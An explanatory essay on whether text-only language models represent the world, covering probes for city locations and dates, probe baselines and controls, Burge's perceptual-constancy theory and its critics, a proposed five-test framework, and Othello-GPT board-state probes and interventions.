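# Do text-only language models represent the world? Board states, maps, dates and colors tested against the standard of perceptual constancy

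## Text-only language models and how their inner states are read

A language model is a neural network that takes a passage of text and computes how probable each possible next word is. A chatbot runs such a network repeatedly, adding one word or piece of a word each time. Some of these networks were trained only on text, without photographs, drawn maps or sound. Yet researchers have recovered the latitudes of cities, the years in which people died, the positions of discs on a game board and the relations between colors from the intermediate numbers these networks compute.

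What these findings establish is in dispute. If a network's inner numbers line up with the latitudes of cities, the network may represent where the cities are, or the numbers may reflect only differences in the words people use to write about northern and southern places. Philosophers of perception know a version of this problem. Tyler Burge, for example, holds that representation of the environment begins with constancy, the ability to track one property, such as a surface's color, while the light that reaches the eye varies. Applying a standard of that kind to a language model takes some knowledge of what the model receives, what it computes and how researchers look inside it.

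### What a text-only model computes

A fixed procedure first splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Names are often split into several tokens. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) ran thousands of names of places and historical figures through Pythia-2.8B, an open research model, and 97% of them were split into more than one token, with a median of three.

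The network looks up a list of numbers for each token and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the lists using information from earlier tokens. The lists at a given layer are called its activations. In Meta's Llama-2 models, each list holds 4,096 numbers in the smallest model and 8,192 in the largest. After the last layer, the network converts the final token's list into the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next.

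Training sets the weights, the billions of fixed numbers that govern these computations. The developers take a passage from a large collection of text, let the network assign probabilities to the next token, and adjust each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next token more probable. They repeat this over about 2 trillion tokens for Llama-2 and 300 billion for Pythia, according to *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023). Latitude is not itself a training target, though it may well appear in the text, since encyclopedias print coordinates.

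A network at this stage is called a base model. To turn it into an assistant, companies have people rate or compare its answers, then adjust its weights to make answers like the preferred ones more probable. This complicates the question of representation, because the raters' judgments give the model information beyond the order of words in text. Gurnee and Tegmark avoided this complication by working with base models.

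Many of today's flagship models fall outside the question because they also process images. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, accepts images, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), and Mistral Large 4 has a built-in image encoder, according to Gölge's *Machine Learns* (2026). If a model was trained on images, a map of Europe recovered from its activations is weak evidence about what it learned from text, because those images may have included maps of Europe. Color raises the same problem, since a captioned photograph of a lemon pairs the word with yellow pixels.

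Most of the text-only models whose inner states researchers study are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their weights. Examples are Pythia, Meta's Llama-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, and Qwen 2.5 7B from the Chinese company Alibaba. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B are no longer new, but *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (November 2026) still uses both. Small research networks trained only on game moves or taxi directions written as symbols also count as text-only models.

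### Reading latitude off the name of a city

A probe is a small predictor that researchers fit to a model's activations after the model has been trained. Gurnee and Tegmark built one for location. They collected the names and true coordinates of 39,585 places around the world, such as Los Angeles and the Caspian Sea. They ran each name through Llama-2 and saved the activations at the name's last token, the first point at which the network has processed the whole name. In the smallest model, this gives a row of 4,096 numbers for each place, paired with the place's latitude.

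The probe is linear: it multiplies each of the 4,096 numbers by a coefficient and adds up the products to predict latitude. The researchers fit it on a subset of the places, the training set, by choosing the coefficients W that minimize ‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖², where A holds the activations and Y the true coordinates. The first term is the squared error, and the second penalizes large coefficients, with λ setting the strength of the penalty. The language model itself does not change during fitting.

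A probe with four thousand coefficients can memorize a lot of the data it is fitted to, so researchers judge it by its score on places left out of the fitting.

That score is usually R². It compares the probe's errors with those of a baseline that always guesses the average latitude. Suppose three held-out towns lie at latitudes 60, 30 and 0, and the probe puts them at 50, 30 and 10. The average is 30, so the baseline's squared errors add up to 1,800. The probe's add up to 200, so R² is 1 − 200/1,800, or 0.89. A perfect probe scores 1, a probe no better than the baseline scores 0, and a worse one has a negative score. For the smallest Llama-2 model, Gurnee and Tegmark report 0.88 on held-out places, latitude and longitude together. That is a high score, but a probe can reach it and still make large errors. In the example above, two of the three towns are off by ten degrees, which is more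 than a thousand kilometers.

### Why a good score can mislead

A probe may do well because it has learned the task itself. Probes are trained on correct answers, and a flexible probe can memorize those answers instead of finding them in the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this effect in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Their real task was to label words with one of 45 parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it wherever the word occurred, so a probe could do well only by memorizing. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, while a probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity. It was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the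 other, although the two probes did about equally well on the real task.

Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) adapted the idea to geography in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* They randomly shuffled the true values among the items ten times and calculated what proportion of the error on the shuffled data the real probe eliminates.

A probe can have high selectivity, meaning that it does much better on true labels than on shuffled ones, even when the model does not represent the property being probed. Gurnee and Tegmark raise such a case against their own result. Suppose the activations hold no geography except one on-off feature per country. A linear probe can give each country's feature a coefficient equal to that country's latitude, which places every town in the middle of its country. The layout of the world would then be in the probe, which learned it from the correct coordinates,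 while the model held only a record of which country each town belongs to. This probe would work on true coordinates and fail on shuffled ones, just as it would if the model did represent latitude. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, therefore goes too far in taking high selectivity to indicate that "the representation genuinely encodes the target property".

Sometimes the input itself contains clues to the answer. One string in the same dataset is "Iowa's Dallas County", and endings such as -heim or -pur also narrow down a location. The activations can preserve such clues without encoding any other geography, even if the network has learned nothing. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) shows that a sufficiently rich network with random weights permits a linear readout of the quantities underlying its input. In the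 paper's simulations, an untrained network about 100 units wide gave an R² close to 1. The paper is about image models, so only its point about method applies here. That point matters most where the input determines the answer, as a list of moves determines the state of a game board, but a probe on a network with random weights will not locate a held-out town whose name contains no clue.

A remedy appeared in October 2026. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes to place every probe score between two reference points. The floor is the score that a predictor reaches from a declared set of simple inputs, for instance the two-, three- and four-letter sequences in a place name, with no language model involved. The ceiling is the best score attainable from the full input. The probe's result is then the share of the gap that it recovers:

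(score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If a probe scores 0.80 where spelling alone gives 0.60 and the ceiling is 1, it recovers 0.20 of a possible 0.40, or half. A probe that scores 0.55 over a floor of 0.10 also recovers half, 0.45 of a possible 0.90, although its raw score is much lower. Garg found similar results in data on gene activity, where raw scores of 0.81 and 0.57, with floors of 0.60 and 0.13, came to 57% and 52% of the gap between floor and ceiling. A negative share means that the probe does worse than the simple inputs.

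For most probes of language models, Garg sets the ceiling to 1, because nobody can estimate, for example, how well an ideal predictor would locate a town from its name. This can only lower a positive share. The estimated floor may be too low, since a better predictor might get more information from the spelling, and the share would then shrink. The shares are therefore approximate, but they still separate the stronger published claims from the weaker ones. Probes for places across the world cover most of the gap between the spelling floor and the ceiling, while probes for places within New York City cover almost none of it.

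Static word vectors are a stronger baseline than spelling. They give each word one fixed list of numbers, often 300 of them, computed once from the words that occur near it in billions of words of text. The word "bank" has the same vector whether it means the side of a river or a lender. No network processes the sentence. To represent a name or a paragraph, researchers average the vectors of its words, which discards their order. Barenholtz refits the published probes on these averages instead of the activations, so any accuracy the probes reach can be achieved with word associations alone.

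The spelling floor reflects only what a probe can learn from the spelling of its training places, whereas static vectors reflect how people write about a place. A probe can therefore beat the spelling floor by a wide margin using textual regularities, meaning patterns in how words follow and accompany one another. Garg allows for this, attributing the margin to what the model adds "through knowledge from its training or through computation".

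Finally, the model may never use the information a probe reads from its activations. Belinkov notes in *Probing Classifiers* (2021) that researchers train the model and the probe separately, and that the probe's score does not depend on the model's output. He describes an experiment in which he and two colleagues altered a training set so that some property of the sentences had the same value in every example and could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict that property from the activations of a model trained on this data.

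### Changing the activations

Interventions address this last worry. Researchers change the activations while the network is running and check the effect on the output. They can delete the direction that a probe reads, swap in activations recorded from a different input, or raise or lower a single value. If a state encodes the decade of a song, changing it should change the decade the model writes.

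Gurnee and Tegmark tried this with one unit in the smallest Llama-2 model, whose value correlates at 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. They gave the model sentences of the form "[title] by [creator] was written in 19", set the unit to a series of values, and tracked the probabilities of the next token. For each of the three famous works they tested, changing this unit alone could change the predicted decade.

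So the unit affects the output, at least for three titles, but it is still unclear what the unit represents. A unit that followed only an era's vocabulary, with words like "jukebox" at one end and "cassette" at the other, might also shift the decade in the output, because an era's words and its dates occur together in text. An intervention of this kind can show at most that a state affects what the model writes next.

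### Two readings of a successful probe

If a latitude probe beats its baselines and controls, and changing the state it reads changes the output as expected, one interpretation is that the model represents where a place is. Gurnee and Tegmark suggest how this could happen. In compressing its training text, a network may learn a compact model of the process that generated the text, and that process includes the layout of the earth.

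On the rival reading, the state encodes a regularity in text that mirrors the thing. Barenholtz explains that texts about places in the same region share words for language, culture and weather, so a network that has to predict the next word will tend to give those places similar activations. A probe can turn those similarities into a map because vocabulary varies with geography. He claims that successful decoding fits either account, not that language models lack inner models of the world.

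The two readings are hard to tell apart because people's writing usually matches the world, so a state that follows the place and a state that follows the prose usually take the same values. Places where the writing suggests a different location can help separate them. Cayenne, the capital of French Guiana, lies on the north coast of South America, about five degrees north of the equator, but it has a prefect, uses the euro and votes in French elections, and much of what people write about it could appear in an article on Lyon. A probe that put Cayenne part of the way to France would be some evidence for the textual reading.

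## Constancy as the test of representing something beyond the input

Tyler Burge, a philosopher at the University of California, Los Angeles, set out his theory of perception in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), which asks what a creature needs before any of its states can represent the physical world. Several twentieth-century philosophers had set demanding requirements. Willard Quine, for instance, held that singling out an object takes a mastery of plurals, pronouns and identity, which infants and animals lack. Burge requires much less. He holds that perception begins almost at birth in humans and that dozens or hundreds of other species have it, including some arthropods, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge*.

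### Registering and perceiving

Plants respond to light, single-celled paramecia to chemicals, and some water pumps to the water level. Burge calls this information registration. A state registers information about a thing if it correlates with that thing, though theorists often also require that the thing cause the state or that the correlation serve a biological function. In *Origins of Perception*, a lecture that Barcellos (2026) translated into Portuguese, Burge grants that many biologists and psychologists call all of this "representation", but he objects that the word adds nothing to their explanations. A botanist can explain why a plant turns toward a window in terms of light, cells and growth, without asking whether the plant got anything right.

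Vision scientists explain how people see sizes, shapes and colors correctly and when people fall into illusions, so accuracy and error are part of their subject. Burge concludes that perceptual states by nature have veridicality conditions, that is, conditions under which they are accurate.

He also denies that accuracy can be reduced to usefulness. Begby's review for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews retells an example of an animal whose predator alarm goes off too often. The animal might become stronger and more agile as a result, so the alarms could be useful even when they are false.

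On Burge's account, states with veridicality conditions are distinguished by constancy, the capacity to represent a thing or property as the same "despite radically different proximal stimulations". Proximal stimulation is what reaches the body, such as the pattern of light on the retina. A person walking around a square table sees one square table throughout, although the images on the retina change and most of them are not square. A person walking away from a loudspeaker hears the music as playing at the same volume, although less and less sound reaches the ears. Burge calls constancy "certainly sufficient" for perception but only conjectures that it is necessary. His critics often treat the two claims as equally firm.

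### Black paper in the sun

The light that a matte surface sends to the eye, its luminance L, is the product of the surface's reflectance R and the illumination E that falls on it:

L = R × E

Black paper reflects about 5% of the light that falls on it, so in sunlight of 1,000 units it sends 50 units to the eye. White paper reflects about 90%, so in a room with 10 units of light it sends 9. The black paper sends more than five times as much light to the eye as the white paper, yet it looks black and the white paper looks white.

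The luminance that reaches the eye is the product of illumination and reflectance. A luminance of 50 could come from black paper with a reflectance of 0.05 under 1,000 units of light, gray paper with a reflectance of 0.5 under 100 units, or white paper with a reflectance of 0.9 under about 56 units. Burge calls this the underdetermination problem. The stimulus is compatible with many states of the world, yet people see one of them. Ganson, Bronner and Kerr note in *Burge's Defense of Perceptual Content* that any given luminance can look like any shade from white to black if an experimenter arranges the surroundings skillfully.

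To see the paper's shade, the visual system has to separate what the paper contributes to the light from what the viewing conditions contribute. Comparing the paper with the rest of the scene helps. Black and white paper lying side by side send 50 and 900 units of light in the sun, and 0.5 and 9 in the room. The ratio is 1 to 18 both times because the illumination cancels out.

But a ratio gives only relative shades, so psychologists need a further rule to explain why people see one sheet as black and the other as white. In 1999, Gilchrist and his colleagues proposed that the highest luminance in the scene counts as white. If the brightest sheet gets a reflectance of 0.9, the other gets 0.9 × 50/900 = 0.05 in the sun and 0.9 × 0.5/9 = 0.05 in the room, which is correct in both places. Under the same rule, a sheet of black paper with nothing brighter in view would wrongly come out white. Ganson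 and colleagues report that the rule accounts for a wide range of real illusions, although the theory of lightness perception is far from settled.

Burge calls rules of this kind formation principles. They work because they favor causes common where the animal lives, and they lead to error when the actual cause is unusual. They only describe what happens in the visual system. The perceiver does not know them, and on Burge's view the visual system does not represent them either, just as the planets do not represent Kepler's laws. An experimenter can therefore establish that an animal has a constancy by varying the conditions and observing what the response varies with, without finding the rule inside the animal.

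### The distality problem

Light reflected from a fly forms an image on a frog's retina, the image changes the activity of the frog's nerve cells, and the frog snaps. The activity of those cells correlates with the fly, the light and the image. A theory of representation should explain why a state like this is about the distal cause, out in the world, when it correlates at least as well with a proximal cause such as the image. Philosophers call this the distality problem. Appealing to correlation makes the problem worse, because the cells' activity usually correlates more reliably with the image than with the fly.

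Early researchers found cells in the frog's retina that respond strongly to small, dark, moving spots, and nicknamed them bug detectors. If those cells alone controlled feeding, it would be reasonable to say that the frog represents spots on its own retina. But later experiments found that frogs usually ignore a small spot cast by a large, distant object and respond to a large spot cast by a small, nearby one, according to a summary by the philosopher Peter Schulte that Adams and Maher quote in *Constancy Mechanisms and the Normativity of Perception*. An object one centimeter wide and ten centimeters away casts an image of the same size as an object ten centimeters wide and one meter away, but these findings imply that a frog that snaps at the nearer object will usually ignore the other.

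So the feeding response occurs with images of different sizes, but the object is the same size each time. Constancy helps with the distality problem because a response that stays the same while the proximal input varies widely corresponds to something beyond that input.

A critic can still argue that the frog represents only the proximal cause, a pattern in its inputs. The frog acts on the basis of its inputs, so some pattern in them must accompany every snap, though it will be a complicated one that combines the size of the spot with cues to distance. Constancy makes this reading awkward but doesn't rule it out.

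Burge gives a further argument in *Anti-Individualism and Perceptual Representation*, an interview with Muñoz-Suárez (2014). Animals ate, mated and found their way around before any of them could perceive, and biologists explain those activities by citing things and properties in the environment. Burge holds that these are the kinds of things perception came to represent. Patterns of stimulation on the retina had no comparable role in what animals did, so he rules them out, at least on the face of it. Which of the remaining properties an animal represents depends on what it can discriminate using its constancies. The argument from animal life is thus a good part of the case that an animal represents a fly rather than a pattern on its retina, and it has no obvious counterpart for a system that neither eats nor moves.

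### Where critics attack the criterion

Ganson and colleagues argue that stable perception is not enough for constancy. Lightness is a clear case of constancy, because a change of illumination can alter the light reaching the eye in the same way as a change of paper, and the visual system must tell the two apart. Burge says that there is a constancy for distance too, since a red circle, a blue square and a rough black moving body can all look equally far away although each produces a very different pattern of stimulation. Ganson and colleagues accept that perceived distance is stable across these changes but deny that it is a constancy in the psychologists' sense, because they see nothing in this case that plays the role luminance plays for lightness. If stability through any change were enough, they argue, the taste of juniper in slightly diluted gin would qualify, even though Burge doubts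 that taste is a form of perception at all.

Burge agrees that "not all selectivity with respect to proximal stimulation marks a perceptual constancy". His critics reply that, once he counts distance as a constancy, he has no obvious way to exclude the gin example. He still treats constancies as a single kind in his later book, *Perception* (2021), where he calls constancy "A Central Psychological Natural Kind" in the chapter on the subject.

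There may also be constancy where the input fully determines the answer. A fruit fly turns when its surroundings move. Its own turning sweeps the scene across its eyes in the opposite direction, and if it responded to that too, it would keep correcting itself endlessly. The fly can avoid this by using signals from its own motor commands. Those signals and the image are enough to tell whether its surroundings moved, without any assumption about what is likely. Burge writes of similar cases, "Here we have computation without representation." Ganson and colleagues find this ad hoc, because Burge had said that constancy suffices for perception and now seems to disqualify a constancy. His reply means that constancy alone is no longer enough, and he has to check separately whether the input underdetermined the answer.

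The same difficulty arises when people judge short distances by the angle of their eyes. Two eyes fixed on one point form a triangle with it, and the distance to the point follows by geometry. Burge counts this as perception and argues that the angles do not determine whether any object is at that point. Ganson and colleagues agree, but answer that the angles still determine the distance.

Begby objects that Burge generalizes from vision. A salmon finds its way back to its home stream partly by smell, through water whose chemical mix keeps changing. Burge concludes that the salmon shows only "a kind of mimicking of direction constancy". As far as anyone knows, no state of its sense of smell determines both the direction and the distance of anything. Begby replies that the salmon picks out one odor profile from a shifting mixture and responds to it as a sign of a particular stream, which looks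 like another sort of constancy. Representing what lies beyond the body does not, by definition, require representing direction and distance. Begby seems to have the better argument, and this matters for text, because a state of a text-only model could hardly be a constancy if it had to resemble sight.

Adams and Maher make a more basic complaint about Burge's account. Shivering has the function of indicating that the body's core temperature has dropped, and it can go wrong, since a mammal can shiver when its temperature is normal. Yet Burge does not call shivering a representation. According to Adams and Maher, the key difference on his account is that shivering has the function of indicating something nearby, while seeing a shape has the function of indicating something farther away. They do not see why distance should make a state accurate or inaccurate. Nor do they think it matters that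 the sensory input in between varies. A sphere's outline looks the same from every side, while a cube's changes, but nobody would conclude that people represent cubes and not spheres.

The sphere example is less damaging than it looks, because a sphere's image still grows as the viewer approaches and changes as the light moves, and because Burge's claim concerns a capacity that the viewer also exercises on cubes. The complaint about shivering is harder to answer. Burge would presumably say that physiologists can explain shivering without mentioning accuracy, while vision scientists cannot do the same for sight, but his argument then depends on the practice of vision science. Springle (2022) rejects that support, arguing in *Perception, Representation, Realism, and Function* that the role of representation in perceptual science does not establish that perceptual states have accuracy conditions.

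Adams and Maher also point out that constancy is imperfect. People systematically misjudge sizes, often erring toward the size of the image on the retina, which psychologists call under-constancy. Adams and Maher object that a constancy mechanism can do nothing about its own errors. If someone says that a window should be shut, the window cannot act on that, whereas a man who tells himself to shut his mouth can. They think a state is inaccurate in its own right only if it belongs to a system that can respond to its mistakes.

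Burge would regard some demands of this sort as over-intellectual, since few animals can reflect on whether they see correctly. Adams and Maher reply that adult vervet monkeys may punish infants for false alarm calls, which would be correction without reflection. The evidence for this is disputed. Training also corrects a language model, but what it corrects is poor prediction of the next token.

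Ganson and colleagues raise another difficulty, taken from Fred Dretske, a philosopher who tied meaning to learning. Suppose a rat learns that corridors with white walls lead to treats. It goes down them because of what white walls indicate, and it would stop if they no longer indicated treats. Now suppose that an animal's perception of a shape triggers a fixed, unlearned reaction. The animal would react the same way even if the shape came to indicate something else. Its perception may show constancy, but what the perceptual state means explains nothing about what the animal does. Burge objects to Dretske that the relevant kinds of learning already presuppose representation, but this objection concerns Dretske's account of where meaning begins and does not explain the fixed reactions.

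Michael Rescorla's *Perceptual Constancies and Perceptual Modes of Presentation* (2014) and Burge's *Reply to Rescorla and Peacocke* (2014) are about modes of presentation, the different ways a perceiver can represent the same property. In the lecture that Barcellos translated, Burge says that there are indefinitely many perceptual ways of picking out any attribute, and that vision science is mainly about those ways. So someone who sees the table from the door and someone who sees it from the window may be in quite different states that still represent the same shape.

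The critics do not deny that constancies exist or that they separate a response to the object from a response to the image. They dispute whether that is enough for a state to count as accurate or inaccurate. The undisputed part of the account can still be used to test whether a language model's state follows a city or the words about the city.

### From light to names

A text-only model takes in tokens as the eye takes in light. Istanbul and Constantinople are names for one city, at about 41 degrees north and 29 degrees east. Writers tend to use the older name when discussing emperors and sieges and the newer one when discussing airports and football clubs, so the two names appear among different words as well as being spelled differently. Paris, by contrast, names both the French capital, at 49 degrees north, and a town in northeastern Texas, at 34 degrees north.

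The words a writer uses for a city depend on the city and on the circumstances of writing, such as the century, the language and the topic. The model receives only the words, as the eye receives only the product of reflectance and illumination. To represent the city consistently across texts, the model would have to separate the city's effect on the wording from the effect of the circumstances.

The comparison is loose in two ways. No equation turns a city and a century into a name. Text also often gives the answer directly: many encyclopedias contain the phrase "Istanbul, formerly Constantinople", whereas light never comes with a label giving the paper's reflectance. A model could treat the two names alike because sentences in its training data equate them. That would be useful knowledge, but it could also be only a textual regularity.

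The objection about gin applies here as well. A state that stays the same when a researcher adds a comma or changes a capital letter is stable, but this is not a useful test of constancy, because such changes would not make one city look like another. The changes worth testing are those that could plausibly mislead a reader who relied on the words alone, such as a change of name, period or language.

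### Five tests

The remaining cases all face the same five questions:

1. Baseline test: does the model's state carry the property better than the surface of the text or static word vectors do?
2. Invariance test: does the state stay the same when the wording or sequence changes and the thing does not?
3. Contrast test: does the state change when the thing changes and the wording hardly does?
4. Use test: does altering the state alter the model's output in the way the property would require?
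5. Separation test: where the thing and the statistics of text come apart, which of the two does the state follow?

The invariance and contrast tests come from constancy, and the separation test is based on the distinction between distal and proximal causes. The baseline and use tests come from probing research and theories of representation, not from Burge's account of constancy.

The list is a working analogue of Burge's criterion, which concerns sensory states. A text-only model has no such states, because it has no organ on which Istanbul or anything else acts directly. Its only connection to the city is through text by people who saw the place or read about it. Burge thinks that people can acquire thoughts about a thing by communicating with others, but he takes such thoughts to depend, in complex ways, on basic perceptual categories. A model that passed all five tests would still not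 perceive anything in Burge's sense, and passing would not give its states the accuracy conditions that he claims for perception. Theories that ground content in structural correspondence or in training history set other conditions.

The baseline test adopts Garg and Barenholtz's comparisons with spelling and with static word vectors. Vision researchers use a similar test. Before crediting an animal with a constancy, they check whether a single feature of the image would predict the animal's response just as well.

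To test invariance, a researcher can run the names "Istanbul" and "Constantinople" through a model and compare the latitudes that a probe reads from the activations. The complete activations need not match, since they also encode which name appeared and probably something about its period, just as Burge notes that there are many ways to perceive one shape. Only the part of the state that supposedly stands for the location has to stay the same. Under-constancy suggests that the result will be a matter of degree. If the probe places Istanbul at 41 degrees north, a reading of 39 for Constantinople would mean that the state has held up fairly well, while a reading of 30 would mean that it has not.

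Invariance alone proves little, because a state that never changed would also be invariant. The contrast test checks whether the state changes when the place does. "She left Dallas and flew to Paris" and "She left Dallas and drove to Paris" differ by only one word, but the second points to Paris, Texas, which is a short drive from Dallas, because nobody can drive from there to France. If the state tracks the place, the latitude read from the activations at "Paris" should be about fifteen degrees lower in the sentence about driving. The change has to be toward the Texan town's location, since a new verb will always change the activations in some way.

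In this test, the clue has to come before the name, or the researcher has to read the state later in the sentence, because later tokens have no influence on earlier states. In the phrase "Paris, Texas", for example, the state at "Paris" cannot reflect the word "Texas". The clue also should not reveal the location by itself, which is why Dallas appears in both sentences.

A single state should pass both the invariance test and the contrast test. A record of the exact wording passes a lax version of the contrast test but fails invariance, while a record that treats everything named Paris as the same thing passes many invariance checks but fails contrast.

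The use test answers Belinkov's worry that a model may never use what a probe finds. It also draws on the philosophy of representation, where Dretske's example of a rat shows what it is for a meaning to affect behavior. A researcher could take the model's state for the sentence about driving, replace the part that encodes location with the corresponding part from the sentence about flying, and then ask the model which language most people there speak. If the state represents the place, the answer should move from English toward French. As with the unit that shifts the decade of a song, this result would leave open whether the state represents the place or only the associated vocabulary.

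That leaves the separation test, for which Cayenne can serve as the example, since much of the writing about it points toward France. Let t be the city's true latitude, b the latitude that a baseline made only of word associations predicts, and x the latitude that a probe reads from the model. The share of the distance from b to t that the model covers is

(x − b) / (t − b)

In an invented example, the baseline puts Cayenne at 45 degrees north, its true latitude is 5, and the probe reads 15. The share is (15 − 45)/(5 − 45), or 0.75. A share of 0 means the state follows the word associations, and a share of 1 means it follows the place. A value in between resembles under-constancy, which the psychologist Stephen Palmer describes as a compromise between proximal and distal matches.

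Low shares are easier to interpret than high ones. If the probe gives 45 degrees for Cayenne, the state reflects the prose. If it gives 5, the state is more accurate than that particular baseline. But text also contains the words "South America", the names of Cayenne's neighbors and perhaps its coordinates, so a stronger baseline built from the same text might also have placed the city correctly.

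## Board positions in models trained on Othello and chess moves

Board games make a cleaner test case than cities, because a text can reveal a city's location in dozens of ways at once, while a game transcript lists only the moves. Anyone can work out the true position after each move, and a program can generate millions of games. Most of the research has used Othello.

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board, and Black moves first. Four discs start in the center, Black's on e4 and d5 and White's on d4 and e5. Each new disc must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in an unbroken straight line between itself and another disc of the player's color. The trapped discs then flip to that color. A player with no such move passes.

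The transcript leaves out the flips. In the games f5 f6 d3 f4 and f5 f4 d3 f6, Black plays the same moves and White plays f4 and f6 in opposite orders. Black's f5 captures the disc on e5 in both games. If White answers with f6 at once, White still holds d4, so f6 traps the disc on e5 and turns it white again. If White plays f6 on the fourth move, Black has already taken d4, so e5 stays black. The final boards differ only on e5, so different moves are legal next: Black can play e6 only in the first game and g3 only in the second. A program that predicts legal moves has to take account of the flips somehow.

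### A network trained on nothing but moves

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on Othello transcripts, starting from random weights. It has eight layers, with 512 activations per token at each layer, and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the center. Nothing in the input indicates that b4 lies next to c4, or that there is a board.

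One version of the Othello model learned from 20 million synthetic games, in which a program picked legal moves at random. The other learned from championship games, drawn from a pool of about 140,000 that human experts had played to win. On held-out games, the synthetic version's most probable next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network.

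A network could get its rate of illegal predictions down to 0.01% by memorizing games. To check, Li and colleagues generated another 20 million games that left out one of the four possible opening moves, which removes a quarter of the game tree. The network trained on these games still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time, so it wasn't recalling memorized games.

Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, looked beyond the most probable move and added up all the probability that the synthetic version assigns to illegal moves. The total stays low but rises as the game goes on, reaching 7.1% at move 58.

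### Reading the position off the activations

To test whether the network computes the board position, Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the activations at the latest move. Always answering "empty" would give an error of about 53%. On the synthetic version, the error of linear probes never fell below 20%, compared with at least 27% on a network with random weights, so training seemed to have added little that a linear probe could detect. Probes with a hidden layer reached an error of 1.7% at the seventh layer. On the championship version, their lowest error was 9.4%, or about six wrong squares per board.

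Hewitt and Liang showed that a probe with a hidden layer can learn a good deal by itself. Because the moves in Othello determine the board state, a powerful enough probe could work out the flips from the moves alone. Li and colleagues therefore trained the same kind of probe on the network with random weights, whose activations still carry some record of the moves. That probe got at least 25% of squares wrong, so most of the computation that tracks flips must take place in the trained network.

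In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found that the linear probes had failed because of how earlier researchers labeled the squares. They relabeled each disc as "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. With these labels, a linear probe got 99.6% of squares right. With black and white labels, a linear probe on the same network got no more than 75%. Guessing the most common state for each square at each point in the game gets 62%.

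The gap arises because a disc's color is a product, which a linear probe cannot compute. Let m be +1 for a disc that is mine and −1 for one that is yours, and let t be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. The disc's color is then m × t, with +1 for black. Suppose the activations encode m and t, each along its own direction. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum, am + bt + k, which has to be positive when m and t are equal and negative when they differ. But the two sums that should be positive add up to 2k, and so do the two that should be negative, so no choice of a, b and k works. A probe with a hidden layer can compute the product, which is why the black and white labels had seemed to require one.

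The relative labels also suit the task, since the rule for a legal move is the same for both players when discs are labeled "mine" and "yours". But the encoding depends on whose turn it is, so a disc that stays black for ten moves switches between "mine" and "yours" at every turn.

Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, could read the board with a linear probe even from a single-layer Othello network. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) tested seven kinds of language model, including Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and found that they also recovered the layout of the board.

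Garg measured how much of this accuracy is possible without a language model by predicting Othello boards from summaries of the moves. The richest summary records which player placed a disc on each square and how long ago, but it doesn't account for flips. In the f4-first game, it would wrongly leave e5 white, its starting color. Even so, a predictor using these summaries gets 80% of squares right with black and white labels and 81% with relative labels. Because the moves determine the board, the highest possible accuracy is 100%.

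By this measure, Garg's linear probe for black and white has an accuracy of 0.74, which is below the floor, so the record of placements is enough to account for it. His nonlinear probe reaches 0.89, closing 45% of the gap between the floor and the ceiling. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" reaches 0.99 and closes 92% of the gap.

Garg fitted his probes on about 4,700 positions per square, fewer than the original studies used. Li and colleagues' nonlinear probe, which had a 1.7% error, would recover about 91% of the gap over the same floor, so the 45% figure is probably due more to the small sample than to the network. Garg also acknowledges that a summary that approximated the flips with rough rules would set a higher floor and lower all these percentages.

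### Changing one disc

None of this establishes that the network's predictions depend on the position. To test that, Li and colleagues altered the activations as follows:

1. Run the network on a partial game and let the probe read the board from the activations at the last move.
2. Choose one square and a new state for it, for example e5 black instead of white.
3. Starting at the fourth layer, nudge the activations at the last move, x, toward values from which the probe reads the altered board. Each nudge is x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x, where L measures how far the probe's output is from the altered board and α sets the step size.
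4. Let the network compute the next layer. That layer also draws on the activations at earlier moves, which the researchers leave alone, and it partly restores the old disc. Nudge the activations again, and repeat until the last layer.
5. Take the N most probable next moves, where N is the number of legal moves on the altered board. Count the illegal moves on this list and the legal moves missing from it.

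Turning e5 black in the f6-first game produces exactly the board of the f4-first game. If the intervention had no effect, the network would still list e6 and omit g3, which would be two errors. Over 1,000 test cases, the network's original predictions averaged 2.68 errors when scored against the altered boards. After the intervention, the average was 0.12.

Another 1,000 cases used boards that legal play can't reach, and the average for these fell from 2.59 to 0.06. These cases are stronger evidence because no transcript in the training data leads to such a board, so the network can't have been retrieving the usual continuations of a familiar sequence.

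Using the linear code, Nanda and colleagues replaced the repeated nudging with addition. To turn one of the opponent's discs into the current player's, they added the direction for "mine" on that square, multiplied by a constant, to the activations at each layer. Errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10, about as far as with repeated nudging. They could also erase a disc, which never happens in normal play, by adding the direction for "empty", which cut errors from 2.73 to 0.02.

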